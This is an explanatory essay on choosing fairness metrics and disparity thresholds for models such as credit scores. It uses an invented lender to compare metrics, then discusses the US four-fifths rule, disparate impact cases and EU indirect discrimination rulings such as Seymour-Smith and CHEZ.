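# Choosing fairness metrics and disparity thresholds under discrimination law and business goals

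## What fairness metrics measure and what discrimination law asks

A fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a decision procedure, often a machine-learning model, treats different groups of people. Lenders, employers, insurers and advertisers use these metrics to check whether, and by how much, a model favours one sex, ethnic group or age band over another. Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union makes only some of these differences unlawful. It covers traits such as race, sex or age, which lawyers call protected characteristics.

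An organisation that wants to check its own model has to choose a fairness metric and a disparity threshold. The threshold is the size of group difference that triggers a consequence, such as a review, a legal presumption or a change to the model. The law seldom sets a number for this threshold, and the common metrics can give conflicting results for the same set of decisions.

An invented lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B, which differ in ethnic origin. A model predicts repayment by scoring every applicant, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off score. In A, 800 applicants would repay, and in B, 600 would, so the base rates (the share of each group with the outcome the model predicts) are 80% and 60%. In A, the lender approves 720 applicants who would repay and 60 who would default. In B, it approves 480 who would repay and 80 who would default.

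### One set of decisions, several gaps

Everything in the table follows from those eight numbers. The notation P(approved | repays) means the probability of approval among people who would repay.

| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(approved) | 780/1,000 = 78% | 560/1,000 = 56% | 0.72 |
| Equal opportunity | P(approved \| repays) | 720/800 = 90% | 480/600 = 80% | 0.89 |
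| Equalised odds | P(approved \| repays), and also P(approved \| defaults) | 90%, and 60/200 = 30% | 80%, and 80/400 = 20% | 0.89 and 0.67 |
| Predictive parity | P(repays \| approved) | 720/780 = 92% | 480/560 = 86% | 0.93 |

Demographic parity means equal selection rates, where the selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The lender approves 78% of A and 56% of B, a gap of 22 percentage points. Dividing B's rate by A's gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.72. Neither figure depends on whether borrowers repay. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source toolkit, suggests using demographic parity when the data misrepresent the world, or when they represent it accurately but the world is unjust. Where neither holds, an analyst may learn little from it. The same page quotes a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan,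 which warns about a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly, at the same rate, from another. The lender could do the equivalent by choosing 780 applicants from B by lot. The selection rates would then match, but about 312 of those 780 borrowers would default.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who qualify, which for a lender means people who would repay. The lender approves 90% of them in A and 80% in B, a ratio of 0.89. Under an 80% test, which requires B's rate to be at least four-fifths of A's, the same decisions fail on selection rates (0.72) but pass on approval rates among repayers (0.89). Much of the gap in selection rates comes from the groups' different repayment rates. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 800 people in A and 600 in B, treat every repayer alike, and still fail on selection rates, at 0.75.

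Ratios also depend on whether one counts approvals or rejections. The lender wrongly rejects 10% of the repayers in A and 20% of the repayers in B, so a repayer in B is twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. For the same people, the ratio of approval rates is 80% to 90%, or 0.89, which makes the disparity look much smaller.

Equalised odds also requires equal selection rates among people who do not qualify. The lender approves 30% of the would-be defaulters in A and 20% in B, so it fails this condition too. Fairlearn's software reports the larger of the two gaps as a single figure, and here both are 10 points. Equal opportunity does not count approvals among defaulters, so it suits cases in which an extra approval does much less harm than a missed one. Both metrics treat the recorded outcome as correct. If the lender gave late payers in A more time before recording them as defaulters, "repaid"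 would mean different things in the two groups and the comparison would be wrong without anyone noticing.

Predictive parity requires that an equal share of approved applicants in each group repay. The shares are 92% for A and 86% for B, so B's approved applicants default nearly twice as often. Equal opportunity points to harsher treatment of B, but a manager who saw only these repayment figures might conclude that the lender was more lenient with B. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when base rates differ.

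Unlike in the invented figures, a real lender learns who repays only among the people it approved. It can compute selection rates and predictive parity from its own records, but it has to estimate how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Employers have the same problem with candidates they didn't hire.

The standardised mean difference compares the scores behind the decisions. It is A's average score minus B's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups. If the lender's scores average 697 in A and 635 in B, with a standard deviation of 100 in each, the standardised mean difference is 62/100, or 0.62. Moving the approval cut-off changes the adverse impact ratio but not the standardised mean difference, because the model's scores stay the same. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 620 produces the approval rates of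 78% and 56%. With a cut-off of 580, the lender would approve 88% of A and 71% of B, and the ratio would rise to 0.81. With a cut-off of 660, it would approve 64% and 40%, and the ratio would fall to 0.62.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that most fairness metrics in credit scoring depend on a cut-off, which may reflect a lender's appetite for risk, its products, market conditions or supervisors' demands. A model can therefore look fairer because the firm has changed its lending policy. The score gap does not depend on a cut-off, but it does not show who gets a loan, and it can include differences among applicants far above the cut-off that do not affect any lending decision.

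Any of these figures can change again when an analyst divides the applicants into smaller groups. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had the higher admission rate overall, but the pattern disappeared within departments. Of 85 departments, four showed bias against women and six against men. Women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. The lender might find something similar if applicants in B mostly wanted unsecured loans. However, smaller groups contain fewer people, and the more groups an analyst tests, the more will fail by chance.

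### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

None of these metrics is a legal test. American courts work with two theories of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Both are most developed in employment law, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. Lending has its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes both theories as applying to credit and housing law too, although the federal government has recently retreated from disparate impact.

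Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An employer who tells a candidate that she was rejected because she is a woman has clearly done this, but few employers say so. Courts therefore let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes a version of this approach in which a rejected candidate first shows that she belongs to a protected class, that she was qualified, and that the job then stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the candidate can try to prove that the reason is a pretext.

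Business necessity is not a defence to this kind of claim. Title VII also bars employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-off scores, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to close a gap in results. If the invented lender were an employer and its model a hiring test, it could not use a cut-off of 580 for B and 620 for A, even though doing so would raise the adverse impact ratio to 0.91.

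Disparate impact covers neutral practices that burden one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to prohibit such practices in some circumstances in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had 95 employees at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it confined Black employees to the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new hires in the other departments to achieve satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed.

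The Supreme Court looked at statistics but applied no formula to them. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case before the EEOC, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests. The adverse impact ratios are 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the battery. The company lost because it had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work, and because employees who met neither requirement were doing their jobs well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. Chief Justice Burger did not dispute this, but held that the lack of such a purpose could not save the requirements: "The touchstone is business necessity." The Court also made clear that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified candidates because of their origins.

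In 1989 the Court made disparate impact claims harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice behind a disparity and left them with the burden of persuasion when an employer offered a business justification. Congress moved that burden to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the specific-practice requirement, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, recounts. A disparate impact case has since had three steps.

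The complaining party must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, which is useful when the process is a model with hundreds of inputs. Title VII does not specify how large the disparity must be. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), courts rely on ratios of selection rates and tests of statistical significance, and generally also want the gap to matter in practice.

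It helps to check both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, because one doesn't guarantee the other. The lender's 22-point gap is more than ten standard errors wide, far more than chance would plausibly produce among 2,000 applicants. With only ten applicants in each group, eight approvals against six would give a ratio of 0.75, but chance often produces gaps that large in such small groups. With 100,000 in each group, approval rates of 78% and 77% would differ significantly, but few people would call the difference large.

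Analysts may also use regression to hold legitimate business factors constant. Chien and colleagues cite the Apple Card, which New York's Department of Financial Services investigated after customers complained of discrimination. The department used regression analysis and concluded in 2021 that the lending policy would not produce a disparate impact. In response to the individual complaints, the bank could point to factors such as credit score, debt and income. The result of such an analysis depends heavily on which factors count as legitimate, because controlling for enough factors that correlate with group membership will make almost any gap disappear.

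Once the complaining party has shown the disparity, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. For the invented lender, the nearest equivalent would be evidence that its score predicts repayment.

Even when the employer succeeds, its practice is unlawful if the complaining party demonstrates an alternative employment practice and the employer refuses to adopt it. For a model, a less discriminatory alternative is another model that meets the business need with a smaller disparity. The statute does not specify how good the alternative must be, and refers only to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel inserts the words "equally effective" in square brackets when it restates this step, but they are not in the statute.

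Some computer scientists use "disparate impact" as another name for failing demographic parity. This is misleading because unequal selection rates are relevant only to the first step of a disparate impact claim, so the lender's model, at 0.72, could be lawful or unlawful.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law has its own pair of concepts, direct and indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually known as the Racial Equality Directive, covers employment and goods and services available to the public, which would include the lender's loans. Under the directive, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation.

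Direct discrimination in EU law resembles disparate treatment, but *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) warns against equating the two. Direct discrimination covers more cases because it requires no discriminatory intent, and it also extends to some proxies for protected characteristics. The EU's Court of Justice treats pregnancy as inseparable from sex. In *Hay v. Crédit agricole* (2013), it found direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation where a bank gave employees benefits on marriage, at a time when same-sex couples in France could not marry. So a model that never receives a protected characteristic might still discriminate directly if one of its inputs amounts to the same thing. The defendant would then have few defences, because EU law permits direct discrimination only under a short list of exceptions,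 such as a genuine occupational requirement.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others. It is lawful only if it is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A standard example is a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excludes most women without mentioning sex. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso et al., 2026) classifies most algorithmic discrimination as indirect, because models typically work through proxies.

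A claimant can prove the disadvantage with statistics but does not have to. The statistics used often differ from the American ratio. According to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (Council of Europe and EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2018), European courts look for evidence that the protected group makes up a particularly large proportion of the people harmed. In *Elbal Moreno* (2012), a Spanish claimant had worked four hours a week for 18 years. Under the pension rules, she would have needed 100 years of such work to meet the 15-year minimum contribution period, and would then have received €112.93 a month. At least 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the Court of Justice found indirect sex discrimination.

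Applied to the lender, the same approach would count rejections. There are 220 in A and 440 in B, so B accounts for 67% of rejections. That figure is meaningful only when compared with B's share of applicants, which is 50%. If B had sent in 100 applications and been rejected at the same rate, it would account for 17% of rejections.

When a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. The directive sets no minimum size for the disadvantage. The lender would then have to justify its model. Limiting defaults is presumably a legitimate aim, and a score that predicts repayment is an appropriate means, but necessity is harder to show. If another model would limit defaults just as well and reject fewer repayers in B, the lender would struggle to show that its own model is necessary. The necessity test partly serves the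 same purpose as the third step under Title VII, but in Europe the organisation bears the burden of proof.

In *Odar v. Baxter Deutschland* (2012), another case in the Council of Europe handbook, a measure failed at this point. A redundancy plan calculated payments for employees over 54 from the earliest date on which they could draw a pension. Johann Odar, who had a severe disability, would have received twice as much under the standard formula. The Court of Justice held that the plan went further than its social policy objectives required, because it did not account for the difficulty severely disabled people have in finding new work as they near retirement.

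The protected characteristics depend on the sector. In employment, EU directives protect racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Weerts and colleagues point out that for goods and services, the directives protect only racial or ethnic origin and sex. If A and B were age groups, those directives would not apply to the invented lender, although national law might. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age.

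No score on a fairness metric settles a European discrimination case. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) notes that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it looks fair on a given metric, and that a real disadvantage may be lawful if it has a proportionate justification. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) says that the prohibition of indirect discrimination gives no "clear black-and-white rule". Weerts and colleagues write that practitioners who ask what value a metric must have to comply with the law will mostly hear a variation of "it depends". The EU's rules for AI systems do not supply this value either because, as Grazioso et al. observe, they do not specify how to measure bias.

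### Four things called a threshold

People in this field use "threshold" for four different things, and a lender can easily apply all four at once.

A review trigger is a disparity at which someone has to look more closely. The lender might tell its analysts to investigate any adverse impact ratio below 0.85. If the model's ratio is 0.72, they review it and may well clear it.

The threshold for a legal presumption of discrimination is the point at which an organisation has to start justifying itself in court. Under Title VII, it is a disparity large enough to satisfy the first step of a claim. Under the Racial Equality Directive, it is a set of facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Neither law gives a figure. The best-known candidate is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal employment guidelines that, according to Fairlearn, is invalid outside that setting.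 An organisation that crosses such a threshold has not necessarily broken the law, and it can still lose a case without crossing one.

An internal tolerance is the largest disparity a firm will accept after examining the causes and the alternatives. The lender's board might set a minimum ratio of 0.75 after weighing legal and reputational risk against lost business. That figure doesn't bind a court, but the firm's staff must follow it. If the ratio were 0.72, they would have to change the model or the lending policy, even if the lawyers thought both were defensible.

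A cut-off score, which is 620 at this lender, sorts individual applicants and is not a disparity threshold. It still affects whether the lender meets the other three thresholds, because changing it changes the adverse impact ratio. Lowering the cut-off to 580 would raise the ratio from 0.72 to 0.81, because the lender would lend to more people with low scores. That would satisfy the board and clear four-fifths, but the model would still go to review. A colleague who proposes to "lower the threshold" may mean lowering the cut-off or accepting a bigger gap.

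## The case for a fixed number

The simplest way to choose a disparity threshold is to adopt a published one. In the United States, that is usually the four-fifths (80%) threshold from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice adopted the guidelines jointly to give employers a single federal policy on hiring and promotion tests.

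### The text of the rule

Under Section 4(D) of the Guidelines, the agencies compare the selection rate for each race, sex and ethnic group with the highest group's rate. They "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. The Guidelines do not apply to age or disability.

If a test has an adverse impact, the employer has to validate it, usually with a study linking the test to job performance, or justify it in some other way. Otherwise the agencies will consider the test discriminatory. No study is needed if the test has no adverse impact. Validation is difficult and expensive, so it can matter a lot to an employer whether its selection-rate ratio is above or below 0.8.

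The agencies start with the selection process as a whole, and if it passes, they will not usually examine its parts. An employer could therefore keep a written test that rejects many women if later stages made up the difference. This is only an enforcement policy, and a woman who failed the written test could still sue over it.

Section 4(D) also has exceptions in both directions. A gap too small to breach the rule may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A gap that breaches the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same test elsewhere.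 If an employer has kept no records and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

### What a number offers

The figure of 80% began as an administrative compromise. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance of 1972 and could find no official explanation for the value. According to one account, the drafters wanted a test of statistical significance but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not run one. Some drafters favoured 70% and others 90%. By 1978 the EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to decide which to pursue first.

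Simplicity is still an advantage. The calculation needs four counts (applicants and selections in each group) and no information about how anyone performed afterwards. The hypothetical lender could calculate its 0.72 in a minute, but it would have to estimate its equal opportunity figures.

The ratio is also easier to compare across firms. Two employers that measure equal opportunity may define a qualified candidate differently, but "selected" usually means much the same thing at both. Raghavan and Kim, who criticize the rule, make a related point in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. Suppose a firm trains a model on the past decisions of managers who undervalued women. Any metric that treats those decisions as correct will show little wrong with the model. Selection rates can be measured without assuming the managers were right, so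 they will still show the gap.

Finally, everyone knows the number in advance, so a developer can check a model before launch, and a board cannot wait to see its results before deciding what counts as a large disparity. SIOP (2025), the American professional society for industrial psychologists, made a similar argument for the Guidelines as a whole, including the rules on validation. It argued that without a common framework, merit comes to mean whatever individual managers believe it is.

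### Statistical and practical significance

Two hypothetical employers show what a ratio leaves out. One selects 14 of 20 men and 10 of 20 women. The other selects 78% of 10,000 men and 76.5% of 10,000 women.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.71 | 20 points | 1.3 |
| 7,800 of 10,000 | 7,650 of 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.5 points | 2.5 |

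The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if men and women had the same prospects. Its formula is √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], where p is the overall selection rate and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. At the small employer, p is 24/40, or 0.6, which gives a standard error of 15.5 points. The 20-point gap is therefore 1.3 standard errors. At the large employer, the standard error is 0.59 points, and its gap is 2.5 standard errors.

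A difference is statistically significant when chance would seldom produce one as large. The threshold is usually 5%, which corresponds to a difference of about two standard errors. The small employer's gap is not significant at that level, because chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in five by the standard-error approximation, and one time in three by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better. If the employer had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.86. The large employer's gap is significant at the 5% level, because chance would produce one that wide only about one time in 90.

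A gap is practically significant if it is big enough to matter. A real gap of 20 points would matter a great deal, while one of 1.5 points probably wouldn't trouble many people. So the four-fifths rule flags the small employer, whose evidence is weak, and passes the large one, whose gap is very small but almost certainly not due to chance. The exceptions in section 4(D) deal with both cases fairly well. The agencies could wait for more data on the small employer, and if it selected at the same rates over five rounds (70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women), the gap would reach 2.9 standard errors. The large employer's gap would also have to be practically significant, and 1.5 points probably is not.

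Significance tests have the opposite weakness to the ratio, because they are very sensitive to the number of applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the large employer's gap would have been only 0.8 standard errors wide. Raghavan and Kim cite an article on this problem subtitled *Being Big is Worse than Being Bad*. Having more applicants does not in itself worsen an employer's ratio, which is a reason to keep a ratio somewhere in the procedure.

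American courts have used both statistical and practical significance without adopting a formula. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court described the first step of a disparate impact case as essentially "a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity". Raghavan and Kim report that judges commonly rely on Fisher's exact test or the chi-squared test, with a conventional cut-off of 10%, 5% or 1%. Courts that also consider practical significance may use the four-fifths ratio but often use other measures.

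Courts do not decide cases on the ratio alone. The lead opinion in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) called the rule only a rule of thumb for the courts. A ratio below 0.8 has sometimes been enough for the first step, but courts have refused to rely on one when the sample was small, and employers with ratios above 0.8 have still had to defend themselves. A plaintiff would therefore struggle with the small employer's figures. Against the large employer, the outcome might depend on whether the court considered practical significance at all.

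### From hiring guidelines to software and lending

Computer scientists who wanted a legal standard for fair models found one in the Guidelines. Watkins and Chen examine a definition by Feldman and colleagues under which a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if the minority group's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the majority's. Developers then built versions of this metric into popular fairness toolkits.

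The Guidelines treat a low ratio as evidence that calls for further inquiry, but the definition treats it as a finding of disparate impact. The definition also drops the exceptions, so selection rates of 14 of 20 and 10 of 20 count as disparate impact. The Guidelines compare each group's rate with the highest rate, while the software metric divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If an employer selected 60% of majority applicants and 90% of minority applicants, the Guidelines' ratio would be 0.67, which is evidence of adverse impact against the majority. The software metric would be 1.5, which passes easily.

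The four-fifths rule has also spread beyond employment. Raghavan and Kim describe vendors in consumer finance, housing and criminal law enforcement who cite it as a measure of legal compliance. It has little legal basis in lending. Watkins and Chen point out that Regulations B and C, the federal fair lending rules, do not mention it, though lenders who want a number have had few alternatives. Even in employment, the rule has less official support than it once did. The earliest federal document Watkins and Chen found that mentions it is a 1974 memo by the Labor Department's contract compliance office, but by 2024 that office's compliance manual no longer mentioned it.

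### The objections and a reply

Raghavan and Kim argue that the rule flags some practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do. Small samples are one cause, and the employer's selectivity is another. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. If it hires 90% and 73%, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the gap amounts to five jobs in the first case and 170 in the second, so the first employer hardly seems the greater threat to equal opportunity.

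Their deeper worry is about developers treating the ratio as a target. In court, the ratio describes what a practice did to real applicants. A developer, however, can have software search for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Others do this by hand, testing a model, removing inputs that contribute to the gap, and rebuilding it until it passes. A ratio of 0.82 that nobody aimed for is some evidence about a selection process, but if an engineer adjusted the model until it reached 0.80, the ratio mostly shows that the adjustment worked. It doesn't show why the gap arose, or whether the model is now worse at predicting one group's performance.

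A developer can also pass without changing the model, by choosing the test data. The invented lender approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in group B. If it tested the model on a sample of B in which 80% of people would repay, instead of the true 60%, it would approve 68% of them, and the ratio would rise from 0.72 to 0.87, though nothing would change for real applicants. A developer can do this unintentionally, since it has to guess who will apply, and a model that passes on applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta. A vendor's claim that its model "passes four-fifths" therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the data.

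Watkins and Chen are more concerned with the legal analysis that the number replaces. They accuse computer scientists of "epistemic trespassing", which means being competent in one field and passing judgement in another where they are not. A single ratio leaves out most of a disparate impact case, beginning with the choice of a comparison population. For example, an analyst deciding whether a fire service in Brooklyn hires too few women has to choose between comparing its staff with the population of Brooklyn and with that of the whole city. A toolkit that prints one ratio has choices like this built in, often without the user noticing.

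Defenders of a fixed number can accept most of this, because a rough first screen does not have to settle liability. The agencies explained in their questions and answers on the Guidelines that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a way to direct their attention to serious discrepancies. Raghavan and Kim themselves think that comparing selection rates is a reasonable place to start in litigation, and they would keep such tests in audits before launch. They would also check the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score have similar outcomes regardless of group. They insist that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims, and New York City's audit law for hiring tools gives no such protection.

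This reply works better for false alarms than for missed cases. If the small employer fails at 0.71, a reviewer spends an afternoon on the file, notices that there were only 40 applicants, and closes it or waits for more data. But if a firm hires 90% of one group and 73% of another, the ratio is 0.81, and a reviewer who relies on it never opens the file. The obvious remedy is to add a significance test and a limit on the gap in percentage points. Section 4(D) already does part of this, but its exceptions make the rule less predictable because the Guidelines give no figure for "practical" significance. An employer at 0.85 can be fairly confident, but not certain, that the agencies will leave it alone.

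The number is therefore more useful for deciding which models to review than for deciding how much disparity is acceptable. It works best when the people whose model is being tested do not choose the test data, and when models that pass can still be investigated. A firm that uses 0.8 as its internal tolerance gives its developers a reason to stop reducing disparity once they reach 0.8.

### The EEOC's plan to rescind the Guidelines

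Early in July 2026 the EEOC published plans to rescind the Guidelines in two steps. The first covers the interpretive parts, which include the four-fifths rule, and the second covers the record-keeping requirements. According to *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), in the National Law Review, the agency projected a final rule on the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective in January 2027. It planned to publish a proposal on the record-keeping requirements in July and then take public comments. The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), reports that the agency gave almost no reasons for rescinding the interpretive parts beyond noting that they predate the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

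On 24 June 2026, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). Five weeks later, however, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which had inherited the Civil Service Commission's role, removed the Guidelines from its own rules for federal hiring. It cited a 9 June opinion in which the Justice Department called them unlawful. The change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

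By 20 October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No news of a final rule had appeared by 5 December 2026, so the four-fifths rule was apparently still in the EEOC's regulations. However, the agency has said it will rely on disparate impact as little as possible.

Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII, and the EEOC says in its summary that doing so would not affect how other agencies interpret them. Private plaintiffs could still sue over a ratio of 0.72. But an employer at 0.85 would lose the EEOC's written assurance that it will not generally treat such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

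## The case for judgement by courts, one practice at a time

Employers in the EU have never had an assurance like the one the EEOC plans to withdraw. Judges there decide whether a disparity is unlawful by looking at the practice, the people it affects and the reasons for it. Many European legal scholars think no metric could replace this judgement. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) describes fundamental rights in EU law as neither absolute nor quantifiable, so courts have to weigh them against each other case by case.

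The argument for having courts judge each practice separately is that the same ratio can arise in very different situations. A ratio of 0.72 may be defensible if a score predicts repayment well and no model with a smaller disparity would serve the same purpose, while even a ratio of 0.89 may be unlawful if the gap has lasted for years and the rule behind it serves no purpose.

### The Seymour-Smith figures

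In May 1991, Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez each lost a job in Britain that they had held for about 15 months. Neither could claim compensation for unfair dismissal, because a 1985 order had extended the qualifying period to two years for all employees. The period had previously been one year at employers with 20 or more staff. They argued that the order was indirect sex discrimination, because fewer women than men stayed in a job for two years.

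| Year | Men who qualified | Women who qualified | Gap in points | Women's rate ÷ men's | Women's exclusion rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 1989 | 72.0% | 63.8% | 8.2 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked the EU Court of Justice how large a disparity had to be. The women's lawyers proposed that anything more than a minimal difference should count if the statistics were reliable and covered the whole workforce. The British government wanted the test to require a markedly different impact. The European Commission suggested a test of statistical significance.

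In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that national courts must check whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men can meet the requirement at issue. The Court doubted that the 1985 figures showed this, but it did no calculation and did not say what gap would have been large enough. It added that a smaller gap might suffice if it persisted and stayed relatively constant over a long period. National judges also had to consider whether the figures covered enough people and whether they reflected chance or a short-term phenomenon, which is unlikely when a gap hardly changes for years.

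The case then returned to London, where both sides accepted 1991 as the relevant year. In the House of Lords' *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), three of the five judges found that the order had a considerably greater impact on women. Lord Nicholls reasoned that for seven years, across the country's entire workforce, only about nine women had qualified for every ten men, and that nobody could dismiss this as insignificant. Lord Slynn, joined by Lord Steyn, thought it would be odd to find discrimination in 1991 but not in 1985, when the ratio had been slightly worse.

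The women still lost, because the majority held that the government had justified the order. The government wanted to encourage recruitment, and it had reports in which small percentages of employers indicated that dismissal law might put them off hiring. This evidence was thin, but Lord Nicholls allowed governments broad discretion in social policy. By 1991, after six years, there was no sign that the order had created any jobs, but the majority thought it was too soon to expect the government to have assessed and replaced it.

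The order would have passed the four-fifths rule in every year, since the ratio never fell below 0.88. Yet in 1985 women were 38% more likely than men to be left without protection. Lord Nicholls left open whether courts should also compare the people who fail a requirement.

### CHEZ, a case without percentages

The judges in the European Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) had far less data but found the case much easier to decide. The electricity company CHEZ had put customers' meters on pylons, six to seven metres up, in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. Meters in other districts were less than two metres up. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the mainly Roma district, complained of discrimination. She was not Roma, but the Court held that the law protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

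CHEZ accepted that it used high meters only in districts known to have a Roma majority. From this the Court inferred, without needing a calculated ratio, that the practice affected Roma in considerably greater proportions. It also held that a "particular disadvantage" does not have to be serious or obvious. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had acted because of the residents' ethnic origin, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it.

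The Court made justification much harder for CHEZ than the House of Lords had made it for the British government. It accepted that preventing fraud and accidents was a legitimate aim, but said that courts must interpret justification strictly when a practice treats people differently by ethnic origin. CHEZ had to prove that customers had tampered with meters, not just call the problem "common knowledge", and explain why the risk was still high some 25 years later. The Bulgarian equality commission had pointed out that other electricity companies had moved their meters back down. The Court thought that even if there was no workable alternative, the harm probably outweighed the benefit, because the practice stigmatised a whole district for what a few people had done.

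The Bulgarian court was to make the final decision, but according to the Justice Initiative's *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to change the height of the meters before the court ruled.

A metric would have added little in CHEZ, because a selection rate doesn't measure the main harms, which were the insult and the difficulty of reading a meter seven metres up. In Seymour-Smith, the judges had nine years of national statistics and still disagreed about whether the gap was big enough.

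In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) found the same looseness throughout the Court's case law. Judges write of "far more" women or "almost exclusively women", and seldom give percentages. When they do, the figure is usually the share of women among the people a rule harms, as in *Elbal Moreno*. The Court has also found 87% and 89% sufficient, and one of its advisers thought 60% would probably be too low. Wachter and colleagues regard this vagueness as deliberate and useful because it lets a court consider how serious the harm is, whether it falls on a minority, and whether it continues an older injustice in that country. A developer who builds one metric and one threshold into a system takes over those decisions without any democratic mandate.

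### Choosing the comparison group

To calculate a disparity, one must first decide whom to compare. In CHEZ, the Court compared all the customers the company supplied in the same urban area. Everyone in Nikolova's district had a meter mounted high up, so a comparison within that district would have found no difference.

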